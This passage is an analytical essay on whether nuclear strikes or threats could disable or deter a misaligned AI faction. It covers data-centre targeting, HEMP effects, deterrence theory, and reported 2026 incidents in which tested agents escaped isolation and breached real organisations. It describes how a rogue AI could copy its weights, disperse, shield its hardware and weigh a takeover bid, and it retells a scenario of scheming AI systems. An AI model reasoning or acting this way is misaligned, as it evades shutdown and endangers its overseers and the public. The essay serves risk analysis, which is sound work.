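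The experiments therefore give no reason to expect that a president would launch missiles because an AI argued for it, but they give more reason to worry about the people who write his briefings. A staff officer who reads hundreds of pages a day might pass on a faction's claims without knowing where they came from, and the president would then hear them from someone he trusted. Short messages and spoken advice would remove the advantage an AI gets from producing a lot of text, although the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

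### When orders do not get through

In 2010, a breakdown at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming disrupted contact between the crews and 50 Minuteman missiles, without any enemy action. An Air Force spokesman quoted in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) blamed a control centre that "didn't wait to take its turn". It had tried to communicate in the wrong time slot, and the crews received information that they could not verify. *Out of Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) passed on early reports of a power failure, but these appear to have been wrong, since the Air Force denied any outage.

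Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board. Pessin (2010), in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*, reports that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s. The 50 missiles were one-ninth of the country's land-based force. The White House heard about the Saturday failure on Tuesday morning, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's news report *Pentagon*.

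Restoring the link took about 45 minutes, longer than a land-based missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States. Security teams then spent several hours inspecting every launch site with cameras to check that nobody had tampered with the missiles. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it had never lost the ability to launch, and officials said that an airborne control centre could have taken over from the crews.

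The incident shows that one bad component could disrupt communication with a squadron for a while, and that the military had another way to reach its missiles. It does not show whether the backups would hold if someone attacked them all at once. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave several reasons to think some would. Some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Networks run on different frequencies and software, and governments can also use AI to defend them.

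Winter-Levy nevertheless considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. An intruder who cannot stop an order might still delay it. But the intruder would have to stay unnoticed inside a closely watched network, and could not rehearse against the real system without revealing the attack.

British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, known as "letters of last resort", which could allow retaliation even after the government had been destroyed. The captain opens the letter after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Such letters help to deter an enemy from destroying Britain, but are of little use for bargaining with an AI faction. A prime minister who wrote the letter months earlier could not have known which data centre to name, and nobody could tell the captain that the faction had since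 given in. A government that wants to bargain needs working communications with its forces throughout the talks, so that it can choose a target, wait, and call off the strike.

Little public information exists about how much nuclear forces depend on commercial networks, but armed forces buy telephone service, satellite capacity and computing from companies that also serve civilians. Although a failure at one of those companies would not expose launch codes, it could leave a president unable to reach some advisers or a base unable to order spare parts, and the effect would grow as a conflict went on.

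### What AI agents broke into in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

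Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are evidence that hundreds of agents can cooperate to reach networked systems that nobody meant them to touch, but not that agents can reach an isolated nuclear system. The agents got past limits placed on them while they ran on connected computers, whereas a missile control centre is protected by an air gap, armed guards and codes that arrive only with an order. The companies and agencies around the nuclear forces need the internet for their work, so they are more like the organisations that the agents entered.

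### Finding silos and mobile launchers

A government could have true information and working communications and still lose its weapons. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that states' ability to carry out a *second strike*, which is retaliation after absorbing an attack, is eroding. States have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate warheads defeat hardening, better sensors defeat hiding, and smaller arsenals leave an attacker fewer weapons to find.

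Their clearest example is missile silos. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent. If an attacker fired one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 would survive at the 1985 rate and about 20 at the 2017 rate. Firing a second warhead at each silo would reduce the 20 to about two, assuming each shot succeeds or fails independently.

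With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each silo, the attacker would still have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200. In practice, the shots would not be independent, because a fault in one type of missile could make many of them fail at once. The owner might also launch before the warheads arrived.

Mobile launchers, which Russia and China use, rely on moving and hiding because they are easy to destroy once found. American forces and their allies struggled to find Iraqi mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved since then, and Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to searching their data. States have published many images of their launchers and shown them in parades, which could provide training material. If AI narrowed the search area enough, an attacker could cover the remaining area with warheads without knowing a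 launcher's exact position.

Lalwani points out that the defenders have cheap countermeasures. They can hang netting over roads, build decoys, move launchers at night or under cloud, and hide them in tunnels. In a war they could also attack the satellites. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's.

Better missile defences make a disarming strike more tempting, because interceptors that could rarely stop a large attack might stop the few missiles that survive the strike. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will soon make missile defence much more effective. Defenders have less than half an hour to find warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell them from decoys, which cost less than interceptors. Building a new system takes years, during which a rival can add missiles or find another way to deliver warheads.

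### Finding submarines

The dispute is sharpest over submarines because they are the strongest reason to expect a second strike to survive. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that sensors almost everywhere, combined with analysis of very large amounts of data, may allow an enemy to reliably detect even moving missiles and submarines. Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

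Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American submarines were becoming vulnerable. The Soviet precedent is a weak guide here because Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters, while American ones sail straight into the open ocean.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why missile submarines are hard to find. American submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other underwater. More computing cannot fully overcome the noise of the sea, because a detector set to catch fainter sounds also raises more false alarms. Jamming and decoys also hinder detection. Russia and China keep their submarines nearer home, where the United States could find them more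 easily but where their own ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. Sensors are also easier to install and maintain in home waters than far away, so Stefanick expects new technology to help the defenders first. He concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

The newest study reaches a similar result by examining the technologies one at a time. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out sound, can improve detection. Sanchez expects gradual gains from it and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. His earlier summary of the research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains why he dismisses the others. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do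 not address the problems that currently limit detection, while satellites and lasers would need advances that are far from plausible in the foreseeable future. Sanchez worked from unclassified research, so a secret breakthrough would not appear in his survey.

*China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a planned Chinese network that would connect seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and use AI to combine their data. Much of it is still at the research and prototype stage, and Horowitz says China has the ambition to build it but not yet the capacity. Asia Times reports a forecast that such systems could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s, along with Chinese claims that only 5 per cent of enemy submarines would survive. It also reports that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute,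 a British defence research body, caution that this would take several connected layers of sensors.

Sanchez and Stefanick's arguments are more convincing for the next decade or two. They rest on how sound travels through water and on the cost of equipping an ocean with sensors. An attacker has to overcome both for every submarine at once, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

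### An attacker without warheads

Nearly all of this work assumes that the attacker is a nuclear-armed state. An AI faction without nuclear weapons would also need another way to destroy the silos it found. Lieber and Press think that accurate conventional weapons can now destroy some of the targets that once required nuclear ones, so a faction that had seized enough missiles or armed drones might attack launchers, aircraft or submarines in port. Submarines on patrol and deeply buried command posts would be much harder to reach.

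A faction could also tell one government where it had found another's launchers, and that government would have to decide whether to stake its survival on the information. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI's claim to know with complete certainty where all of China's weapons were. The president might well suspect an error even if the AI were loyal to him, and a misaligned AI would also have a motive to deceive him.

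The optimistic forecasts also assume that technology advances gradually and that rivals have time to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, and Lalwani concedes that a very fast jump in AI capability could change her conclusion. A war between AI factions might follow such a jump. Software can improve in weeks, but someone still has to manufacture underwater sensors, transport them and put them in the sea, so in its first months a faction would find submarines about as hard to detect as states do today.

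The countries with the fewest weapons have the least margin for losses. Britain has only its submarines, and a faction or a hostile neighbour would have fewer places to search for Pakistan's stored warheads. Silos and submarines also suit different tasks. Commanders can reach silo crews quickly, but everyone knows where the silos are. Submarines are far more likely to survive but harder to contact, and Stefanick notes that they deter only if they can receive orders at any time. If a government gave a faction one day to comply, it would have to be able to tell a submarine within that day whether to fire.

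## Working out what nuclear strikes would cost an AI faction

A government that can still order its missile crews to launch needs targets. An AI faction has no capital city or population of its own, and the file that defines it is easy to copy, but it needs chips, electricity, cooling, data links, factories and human helpers. Much of that equipment is large, fixed in place and visible on satellite images. How much the faction would lose, which is a separate question from whether it would fear the loss, depends on how much a strike could destroy, how quickly the faction could replace it, and what the explosions would do to people.

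### Copies of a model and the power to run them

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A faction's helpers could hide such drives on every continent, and no government could find and destroy them all. Even without helpers, a model is easy to copy over a network. Vox notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI trying to avoid a shutdown would quickly copy itself to any servers it could reach.

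A stored copy of an AI does nothing until somebody runs it on chips. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the trillion weights would take 13 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 18 kilowatts, which a small office building's electricity supply could provide. A faction could therefore keep at least one copy of itself running after losing nearly all its hardware.

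The faction would lose scale. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of nearly 1.5 million H100s, enough for more than 110,000 groups of 13. A faction with that much capacity can run huge numbers of copies at once, search many networks for weaknesses and train better successors. With a few hundred chips, it would have the same goals and knowledge but do everything more slowly.

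The presence of a rival makes this loss more serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faction A has 60 units of computing power and faction B has 40. If a government destroyed half of A's, A would have 30 units and fall behind B, even though the strikes would not have come close to eliminating it.

### How many data centres there are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds large AI data centres by combining satellite images with building permits and company statements. At the end of November 2026 it listed 99 sites, which could draw 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment and 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. The larger figure is almost twice New York City's peak demand. The five largest sites by power were all in the United States.

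| Site and owner | Power for computing, in megawatts | Capacity, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the sites in its database hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The five largest sites account for 28 per cent of the power listed in the database. If computing capacity is roughly proportional to power, they hold about an eighth of the world total.

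Those five hold an average of about 2.6 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity each, and the other 94 hold about a third of one per cent each. After 99 successful strikes, around half of the world's capacity would remain, much of it in places Epoch has not mapped. The institute says data centres below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could add up to a significant amount.

Other counts also show capacity that is partly concentrated and partly spread out. *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026), from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, covers "hyperscale" data centres, which belong to the largest cloud and internet companies and do much besides AI. Twenty states or metropolitan areas hold 60 per cent of the capacity of these data centres, and the next twenty hold another 19 per cent. Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing alone account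 for 17 per cent. Both include or adjoin a national capital, so a nuclear strike on either cluster could hit the seat of government of a nuclear-armed state.

There are many more buildings than clusters. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) counted 1,297 large hyperscale sites worldwide. Its *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) adds that companies are planning or building almost 1,500 more large data centres of all kinds.

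The biggest sites are also getting bigger. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028, two and a half times that of Colossus 2 now. A faction that needed to train very large models would struggle without such sites, so the most valuable targets may become more valuable even as the number of targets grows.

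### Striking a data centre

A W76-1 submarine warhead would knock down most ordinary houses within about three kilometres if it exploded in the air at the most destructive height. Few data centres within that distance could keep working. But Epoch counts buildings up to about ten kilometres apart as one data centre, so destroying a spread-out campus might take two or more warheads.

A much smaller weapon could also stop an AI data centre. The cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation that Epoch AI uses to recognise these sites from the air normally stand outdoors. Conventional missiles could wreck this equipment and leave the chips intact but useless until it was repaired. A government might need only to send police to a site on its own territory or order the power company to disconnect it. Epoch found that five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity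 at the end of 2025, so orders to a few boards of directors could reach a large share of it, if the companies still controlled their own machines.

Nuclear weapons would therefore add little in the United States, where the largest sites are, unless a faction had armed itself well enough to defend those sites. They would add more against a site in a hostile country or deep underground, but the hostile country may have nuclear weapons too, and attacking a buried site would cause far worse fallout.

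A strike could also hit the wrong faction. Epoch says that who uses a given data centre is often secret, and it lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as the users of Colossus 2. If models from different companies became rivals, one building might house several of them, and destroying it could weaken the side that a government wanted to help.

### Power, networks, factories and workers

A government could target what data centres need to run, most obviously electricity, since they stop at once without power. Most have diesel generators for emergencies, but Epoch finds that the largest sites increasingly have much less backup power than they need at their peak. Some run on their own gas turbines, so they depend on a pipeline instead of the grid. Attacking the grid would affect data centres that nobody had mapped, but it would also cut off power to the surrounding towns.

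Networks are a weaker target. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considers how the United States might shut down the internet. Submarine cables reportedly carry more than 99 per cent of internet traffic between continents, and more than 600 are in service or planned. Large networks also meet at exchange points, which number more than 1,500 by one count. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic.

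If nuclear strikes destroyed the main internet exchange points, satellites, private cables and links within countries would still work, and a capable AI might find routes through them. Even without the internet, each copy of a faction would keep running where it already was. Using warheads this way would be horrific, because some of the main exchange points are in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London, and absurd, because technicians could disconnect the equipment by hand.

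Destroying chip factories would do more lasting damage, but slowly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, so without new chips a faction's capacity would soon stop growing. But chips last for several years, so this would matter little in a short war. If the factories survived, a faction could eventually replace a lost data centre, since companies now build large ones on empty land in under two years. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, replacing Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion.

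Human helpers are the hardest item on this list for a government to threaten. Killing the people who repair power stations would hurt a faction, but they are among the people the government is trying to save.

### Vermeer's calculation for bursts in space

The alternative to striking sites one by one is a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse* (HEMP), the burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. Vermeer's paper, published in November 2025, has the most direct analysis of using HEMP against an AI. He imagines an AI that has spread around the world and threatens the survival of the American government or humanity, and asks what the United States could do alone, at short notice and worldwide. He examines HEMP, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would take up the rogue AI's computing resources or hunt it down.

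He left out missile strikes on power plants and computing sites because a first look suggested they would be hard to extend worldwide. He also left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, so his results help estimate how much damage HEMP could do, but not what a government could gain by threatening to use it.

A HEMP has three parts. The first, E1, is very fast and intense, and the second, E2, resembles lightning. The third, E3, is slower and lasts longer, and can severely damage long-distance power lines and the equipment connected to them. Vermeer concentrates on E1, which does the most damage to electronics, and treats the harm from E3 mainly as collateral damage.

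The E1 field at ground level can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. A conductor one centimetre long, a hundredth of a metre, would then pick up 500 volts:

50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts

The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion can permanently damage small electronic components. Longer wires collect more energy, so devices on long cables are at greater risk. The pulse's electric field tends to level off at around 50,000 volts per metre, so above a certain yield, a larger warhead hardly strengthens it.

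Buildings weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows provides 20 decibels of shielding, so the field inside is a tenth as strong as the field outside, and the same centimetre of conductor would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Masonry and concrete provide less shielding, but still a significant amount. Many modern devices also have protection against static electricity that would absorb some of the pulse, though how much varies widely. Vermeer considers the overall damage highly uncertain even at peak strength. Large computing buildings may be among the better-shielded targets.

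Another limit is the area that a strong pulse can cover. To produce peak fields on the ground, a warhead generally has to explode below about 100 kilometres. The pulse may then cover more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would receive less than half the peak strength, and only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive more than three-quarters of it. Exploding the warhead higher up would affect a larger area more weakly.

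Covering the contiguous United States, about 8 million square kilometres, with strong fields would take about 80 bursts by simple division. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150:

15,000,000 square kilometres ÷ 100,000 square kilometres per burst = 150 bursts

This is fewer than a tenth of the warheads that the United States has deployed. But each burst strips electrons from atoms in the upper atmosphere, and the air has to recover before another burst can produce a full pulse. Nobody knows how long a government would have to wait between bursts. All these counts are rough because Vermeer read the areas off a chart in a 2010 engineering report.

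Epoch lists seven AI data centres in Ohio, which covers about 116,000 square kilometres. One well-placed high-altitude burst could put most of the state under strong electromagnetic fields, possibly including all seven sites. However, it might leave the chips working, and it would also damage the electrical systems of nearly 12 million people. Direct strikes would take at least seven warheads, but their results would be much more certain.

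| | Warhead exploding over a data centre | HEMP burst |
|---|---|---|
| Area of heavy effect | About 30 square kilometres | About 100,000 square kilometres |
| Damage to the chips | Almost certain nearby | Unknown, and less inside shielded buildings |
| Reaches sites nobody has mapped | No | Yes, if they are below it |
| Can single out one faction | Only if the faction has the site to itself | Almost never |
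| Direct deaths | Everyone close by, and many more near a city | Few at first |
| Effect on the power grid | Mostly local | Possibly regional or national |

### Four conditions for using it

Vermeer argues that HEMP would be a workable response only if all of the following were true.

1. The pulse would do enough damage to the ground-based electronics that the AI needs. Nobody can confirm this without setting off a real burst. The pulse might stop some data centres by disabling the power grid even if their chips survived.
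2. The United States would have enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them. Vermeer assumes it could cover a limited set of targets, such as one country's data centres. A worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of bursts.
3. The attack would do more harm to the AI's ability to reach its goals than to humanity's efforts to survive. People would have to know this before they fired.
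4. Other nuclear-armed states would not be likely to respond with a massive attack of their own.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four could hold, especially if the aim were a worldwide effect. A government that knew where the AI was running would do better to cut power to those data centres or that region. He would use HEMP only as a last resort.

A government trying to bargain would need somewhat less. It might threaten a burst over one region, hoping never to carry it out, so it would not need hundreds of warheads. The first, third and fourth conditions would still matter, because a faction could work out that a pulse might miss its chips, black out millions of homes and start a nuclear war.

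### What people would lose

HEMP would harm people mainly by cutting off electricity. Without it, water pumps and refrigerators stop, filling stations cannot pump fuel, and hospitals can run on generators only until their fuel runs out. Engineers disagree about whether the slow E3 pulse would mostly cause blackouts that operators could reverse or would destroy many large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace. Reversible blackouts would be a disaster lasting days or weeks, while the loss of many transformers could kill very large numbers of people through hunger, thirst and disease.

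The faction would suffer from a long blackout too, but it could wait for the power to come back. An unplugged drive with a copy of its weights would probably survive the pulse and could stay unused for years, whereas a city needs water within days.

Fallout depends on where the warhead explodes. A burst in space draws up no soil and drops very little radioactive material nearby. An air burst over a data centre causes relatively little local fallout if the fireball does not touch the ground. A burst at or just below the surface, which a government would choose against a bunker, throws up large amounts of radioactive dust that can kill people far downwind. A faction could exploit this by putting its machines underground near a city.

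Climate effects would come mainly from smoke. If many cities burned, soot could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the war. Scientists disagree about how much soot would get that high and how severe the cooling would be. A few strikes on isolated campuses would probably produce too little smoke to affect the climate much. A hundred strikes that included Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing could start far larger fires, and a full exchange between nuclear-armed states would be worse.

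Retaliation is therefore the largest of these dangers. Vermeer warns that, without communication between governments and a credible signal of intent, an American HEMP attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but they cannot show that its target is a data centre. There would be an explosion above the country, and then radars, telephones and power lines would fail, much as expected before a full-scale attack. Even partner nations might retaliate. China appears to be moving towards launching on warning, which would leave its leaders less time to learn the attack's purpose.

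Agreeing in advance would reduce this danger. Vermeer thinks governments that planned together before a crisis could coordinate local and national responses instead of relying on one country's worldwide attack. China and the United States could then each shut down machines on their own territory. But such cooperation would remove much of the need for nuclear strikes. A government without an agreement would have to explain itself over networks that a faction might be able to jam or imitate.

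### How dispersal, shielding and robots change the balance

These estimates apply to AI systems that run mostly in large, ordinary buildings with people to look after them, and a faction expecting an attack would try to change those conditions.

An AI faction's easiest defence against direct strikes would be to disperse. If it moved its copies from five large sites to hundreds of small ones, a government would have to find each site and would gain much less from each warhead. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing capacity is not used by the leading AI companies, so the necessary chips exist. A faction that started at one company could spread to many other companies' machines, though it would have to buy access or break in.

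Spreading out would also make it harder for the faction to train a stronger successor. Thousands of chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, and links between distant sites are slower than those inside a building. Separate copies can work on separate tasks without this problem, so a dispersed faction could go on planning, writing software and attacking networks. But a threat to destroy its largest sites might still matter to it, especially if its rival kept training.

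Shielding protects mainly against HEMP. Every 20 decibels of shielding cuts the field by a factor of ten, so a building with 40 decibels would reduce 50,000 volts per metre to 500. One centimetre of conductor inside would pick up 5 volts, about the working voltage of many ordinary electronic devices. The American armed forces and the Department of Homeland Security have published guidelines for shielding critical equipment. Builders also have to protect the places where power and data cables enter, because long cables can carry a surge through the wall. None of this would save a building close to a nuclear explosion, though burying it deeply might.

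Dispersal and shielding are hard to combine at first. A faction hiding on borrowed machines in hundreds of offices and universities could not easily add metal walls to all those buildings. If it gathered its chips in a few shielded buildings, it would give a government a short list of targets again, and the construction would be visible. Combining the two defences would be easier if the faction had time and robots to build many protected sites.

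Robots would also change which side could recover from a blackout. At present, a HEMP attack that disabled the grid would hurt a faction partly by harming the workers who repair the grid and deliver fuel, and people depend on those same workers. A faction with its own machines to repair power lines and replace failed chips would lose much less. Vermeer's third condition would then fail. He warns that shielded robots might survive a pulse largely unaffected, and that an AI might restore its other abilities from backups, while people had lost the computers, telephones and electricity they needed to fight it.

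## Judging whether a nuclear threat would deter an AI faction

A government could launch nuclear strikes to weaken an AI faction, or threaten to launch them to deter it. The American economist Thomas Schelling separates these two uses of force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his book on Cold War strategy. Brute force works even against weeds and floods, but a threat works only on a party that has something to lose and can avoid the loss by behaving differently.

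In his account, a threat needs four things:

1. Ability to hurt. The threatener can destroy something the target values.
2. Will. The target believes the threatener would do it.
3. A clear message. The target knows which actions would bring the harm and which would not.
4. Assurance. The target believes it will escape the harm if it holds back.

Schelling gives the example of a driver who claims the road by risking a collision. This works if the other driver sees him, controls his own car and cares about his own safety, but it fails against an unmanned vehicle. An AI faction could see the danger and change course, but nobody knows whether it would care about anything as much as a driver cares about his safety.

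### What an AI has to lose

A threat can discourage an attack through *denial*, which makes the attack more likely to fail, or *punishment*, which leaves the attacker worse off even if the attack succeeds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) draws this distinction in an analysis of deterrence between states that are developing AI.

Destroying a faction's data centres would mainly be denial, because it would leave the faction with less computing power to fight with. Denial can influence an AI that feels no fear or pain, as long as it wants its plan to succeed. But the strike has to come early enough to stop the plan. Schelling observes that killing a hundred million Soviet citizens in retaliation would do nothing to stop a Soviet attack already under way. Missiles can arrive within an hour of an order, but a government might need days to recognise that a takeover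 had begun.

Punishment is harder because a faction has no cities. A government could threaten the faction's human helpers, but they and the faction might see the danger very differently. Schelling describes how the bombing of London in 1940 terrified the people under the bombs, while Churchill saw a few casualties as a cause of inefficiency that would not change his decisions. A threat against a faction's technicians might likewise frighten them into leaving, while the faction would care only about losing their labour.

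### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts of a threat fit together. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI and complete failure is worth 0. If the AI thinks an attempt would succeed with probability 0.30, the attempt is worth 0.30 to it without a threat.

A government then announces that it will answer any such bid with a nuclear strike. The AI puts the probability that the government would carry out the strike at 0.5 and expects the strike to remove 40 per cent of its prospects. The bid is now worth:

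0.30 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.24

The threat has reduced the value of the bid by a fifth, from 0.30 to 0.24. Whether this changes the AI's decision depends on what it could expect if it did not act, such as continued operation, a share in a later settlement or a better chance next year. The threat changes the decision only if not acting is worth between 0.24 and 0.30. If not acting is worth 0.35, the AI would hold back even without the threat, and if it is worth 0.10, the AI would attack despite the threat.

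An AI that expects people to shut it down soon would fall below that range. If it valued not acting at 0.05, the bid would still be worth 0.18 to it, more than three times as much, even if it were certain of the strike.

The table shows how likely the AI would have to think the strike was before it preferred to hold back.

| Value to the AI of not acting | Strike removes 40% of its prospects | Strike removes 90% of its prospects |
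|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.24 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.15 | Not deterred even by a certain strike | 56% |
| 0.05 | Not deterred even by a certain strike | 93% |

A weak threat is enough to deter an AI that is nearly content to wait, while an AI with almost nothing to lose would have to expect near-certain ruin. A government can therefore deter an AI more effectively by improving its prospects if it holds back than by adding warheads. If the government raised the value to the AI of not acting from 0.05 to 0.25, the original threat would be enough.

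A rival faction would affect the calculation in two opposite ways. A strike would do the AI more harm, because the rival could overtake it while it recovered. If the strike removed 70 per cent of its prospects instead of 40, the bid would be worth 0.195, less than the 0.27 from waiting. But waiting would also be worth less, because the rival could keep growing. If the value of waiting fell to 0.15, the AI would make its bid despite the heavier threat.

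### Whether an AI would fear destruction

The example assumes risk neutrality, meaning that a 30 per cent chance of the prize is worth exactly 30 per cent of the prize. Most people are risk-averse when the stakes are high. Few would give up a secure, modest life for a one-in-ten chance of ruling the world and a nine-in-ten chance of death.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two misaligned AI systems, Agent-4 and Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at 10 per cent. The scenario gives two reasons why they fear annihilation less than people do. The first is that they could survive for years without achieving any of their goals, because they expect the United States, which has more computing power, to develop an AI that will make them irrelevant. People in the same position might hope for a tolerable life under someone else's rule.

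The second reason is the size of the prize. Agent-4 and Deep-2 hope eventually to control whole galaxies, and they are "scope-sensitive", meaning that they value a prize roughly in proportion to its size. To take invented numbers again, a 10 per cent chance of a million star systems averages out at 100,000 systems. An AI that simply counted systems would prefer that chance to a guarantee of keeping one system, while nearly all people would choose the guarantee.

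The opposing argument is that an AI with long-term goals has a great deal to lose. Software does not age, so such an AI could wait decades for a better opportunity, and its destruction would end all its future chances. If the AI can still win the prize later, doubling the prize doubles the value of a safer attempt in ten years as well as the value of attacking today. By this reasoning, a patient AI with a 10 per cent chance of winning now and a 40 per cent chance later should wait, however large the prize.

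The two arguments therefore differ mainly in what they assume the AI expects to happen if it waits. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are in a hurry because the American system, Elara-3, is improving faster than they are. A faction whose position was stable or improving would have a reason to be careful, even if it valued the galaxies just as much.

A risk-neutral AI does not necessarily prefer war. When the United States responds with restraint to an attack on one of its companies' data centres, Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably cannot cause a large enough war, and they offer Elara-3 a deal. Together they receive three-quarters of space, which is worth far more to them than a 10 per cent chance of everything. They can demand so much partly because Elara-3 is risk-averse, like the people it represents.

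The AI Futures Project's story is useful for its reasoning but gives little evidence of how likely such an outcome is. Its author thinks the deal could also have collapsed into world war, and chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague who commented on the scenario, thought it unfolded too fast and too optimistically, but said similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

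Other kinds of AI might not fit either argument. One that cared only about finishing a task this week would hardly consider what happened afterwards. One that expected a hidden copy of its weights to survive might see a strike as only a long interruption. Schelling writes that using a threat requires knowing what the adversary treasures and what scares him, and a government might have to guess at both with a misaligned AI.

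### Whether the AI would believe the threat

Even an AI that valued its data centres highly would ignore a nuclear threat from a government it thought was bluffing. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, while some French people doubted that those troops would defend France. A country hardly needs to say that it will fight for its own territory, but it has to persuade others that it would accept terrible losses for anything else.

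A nuclear threat against an AI faction is hard to believe because people would suffer much of the harm, including blackouts and retaliation by other states. An American president might even have to threaten his own country. A faction could read the published estimates of these effects and conclude that the president would back down.

A threat can deter even if carrying it out would also hurt the threatener, as long as the target believes it. Schelling points out that pedestrians deter trucks by stepping out in front of them, although the pedestrians would be hurt far worse. He also cites a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who carries explosives in his coat and keeps his hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. A responsible government cannot easily build that reputation, and an AI that had studied the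 government's past decisions might not be convinced by a sudden show of recklessness.

There are three ways to make such a threat more believable:

- Remove the choice. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to stand and fight. The nuclear equivalent would be automatic retaliation, which creates dangers of its own.
- Begin with something smaller. Schelling notes that tanks sent against rioters may lack credibility because they threaten too much, so the army gave them a mildly electric bumper to keep people off. A government could first disconnect a data centre and then attack it with conventional missiles. By accepting the costs of each step, it would give the faction more reason to expect the next one.
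- Reserve the threat for the worst cases. If people expected a faction to kill them anyway, the harm from a nuclear strike would no longer be a strong reason to hold back.

A nuclear threat may not deter an AI faction from making small gains. The faction might believe that a government would use nuclear weapons to prevent extinction, but not to recover a city's water network. The faction could therefore advance in steps too small to justify a nuclear strike. Schelling calls this "salami tactics", because the opponent takes one thin slice at a time.

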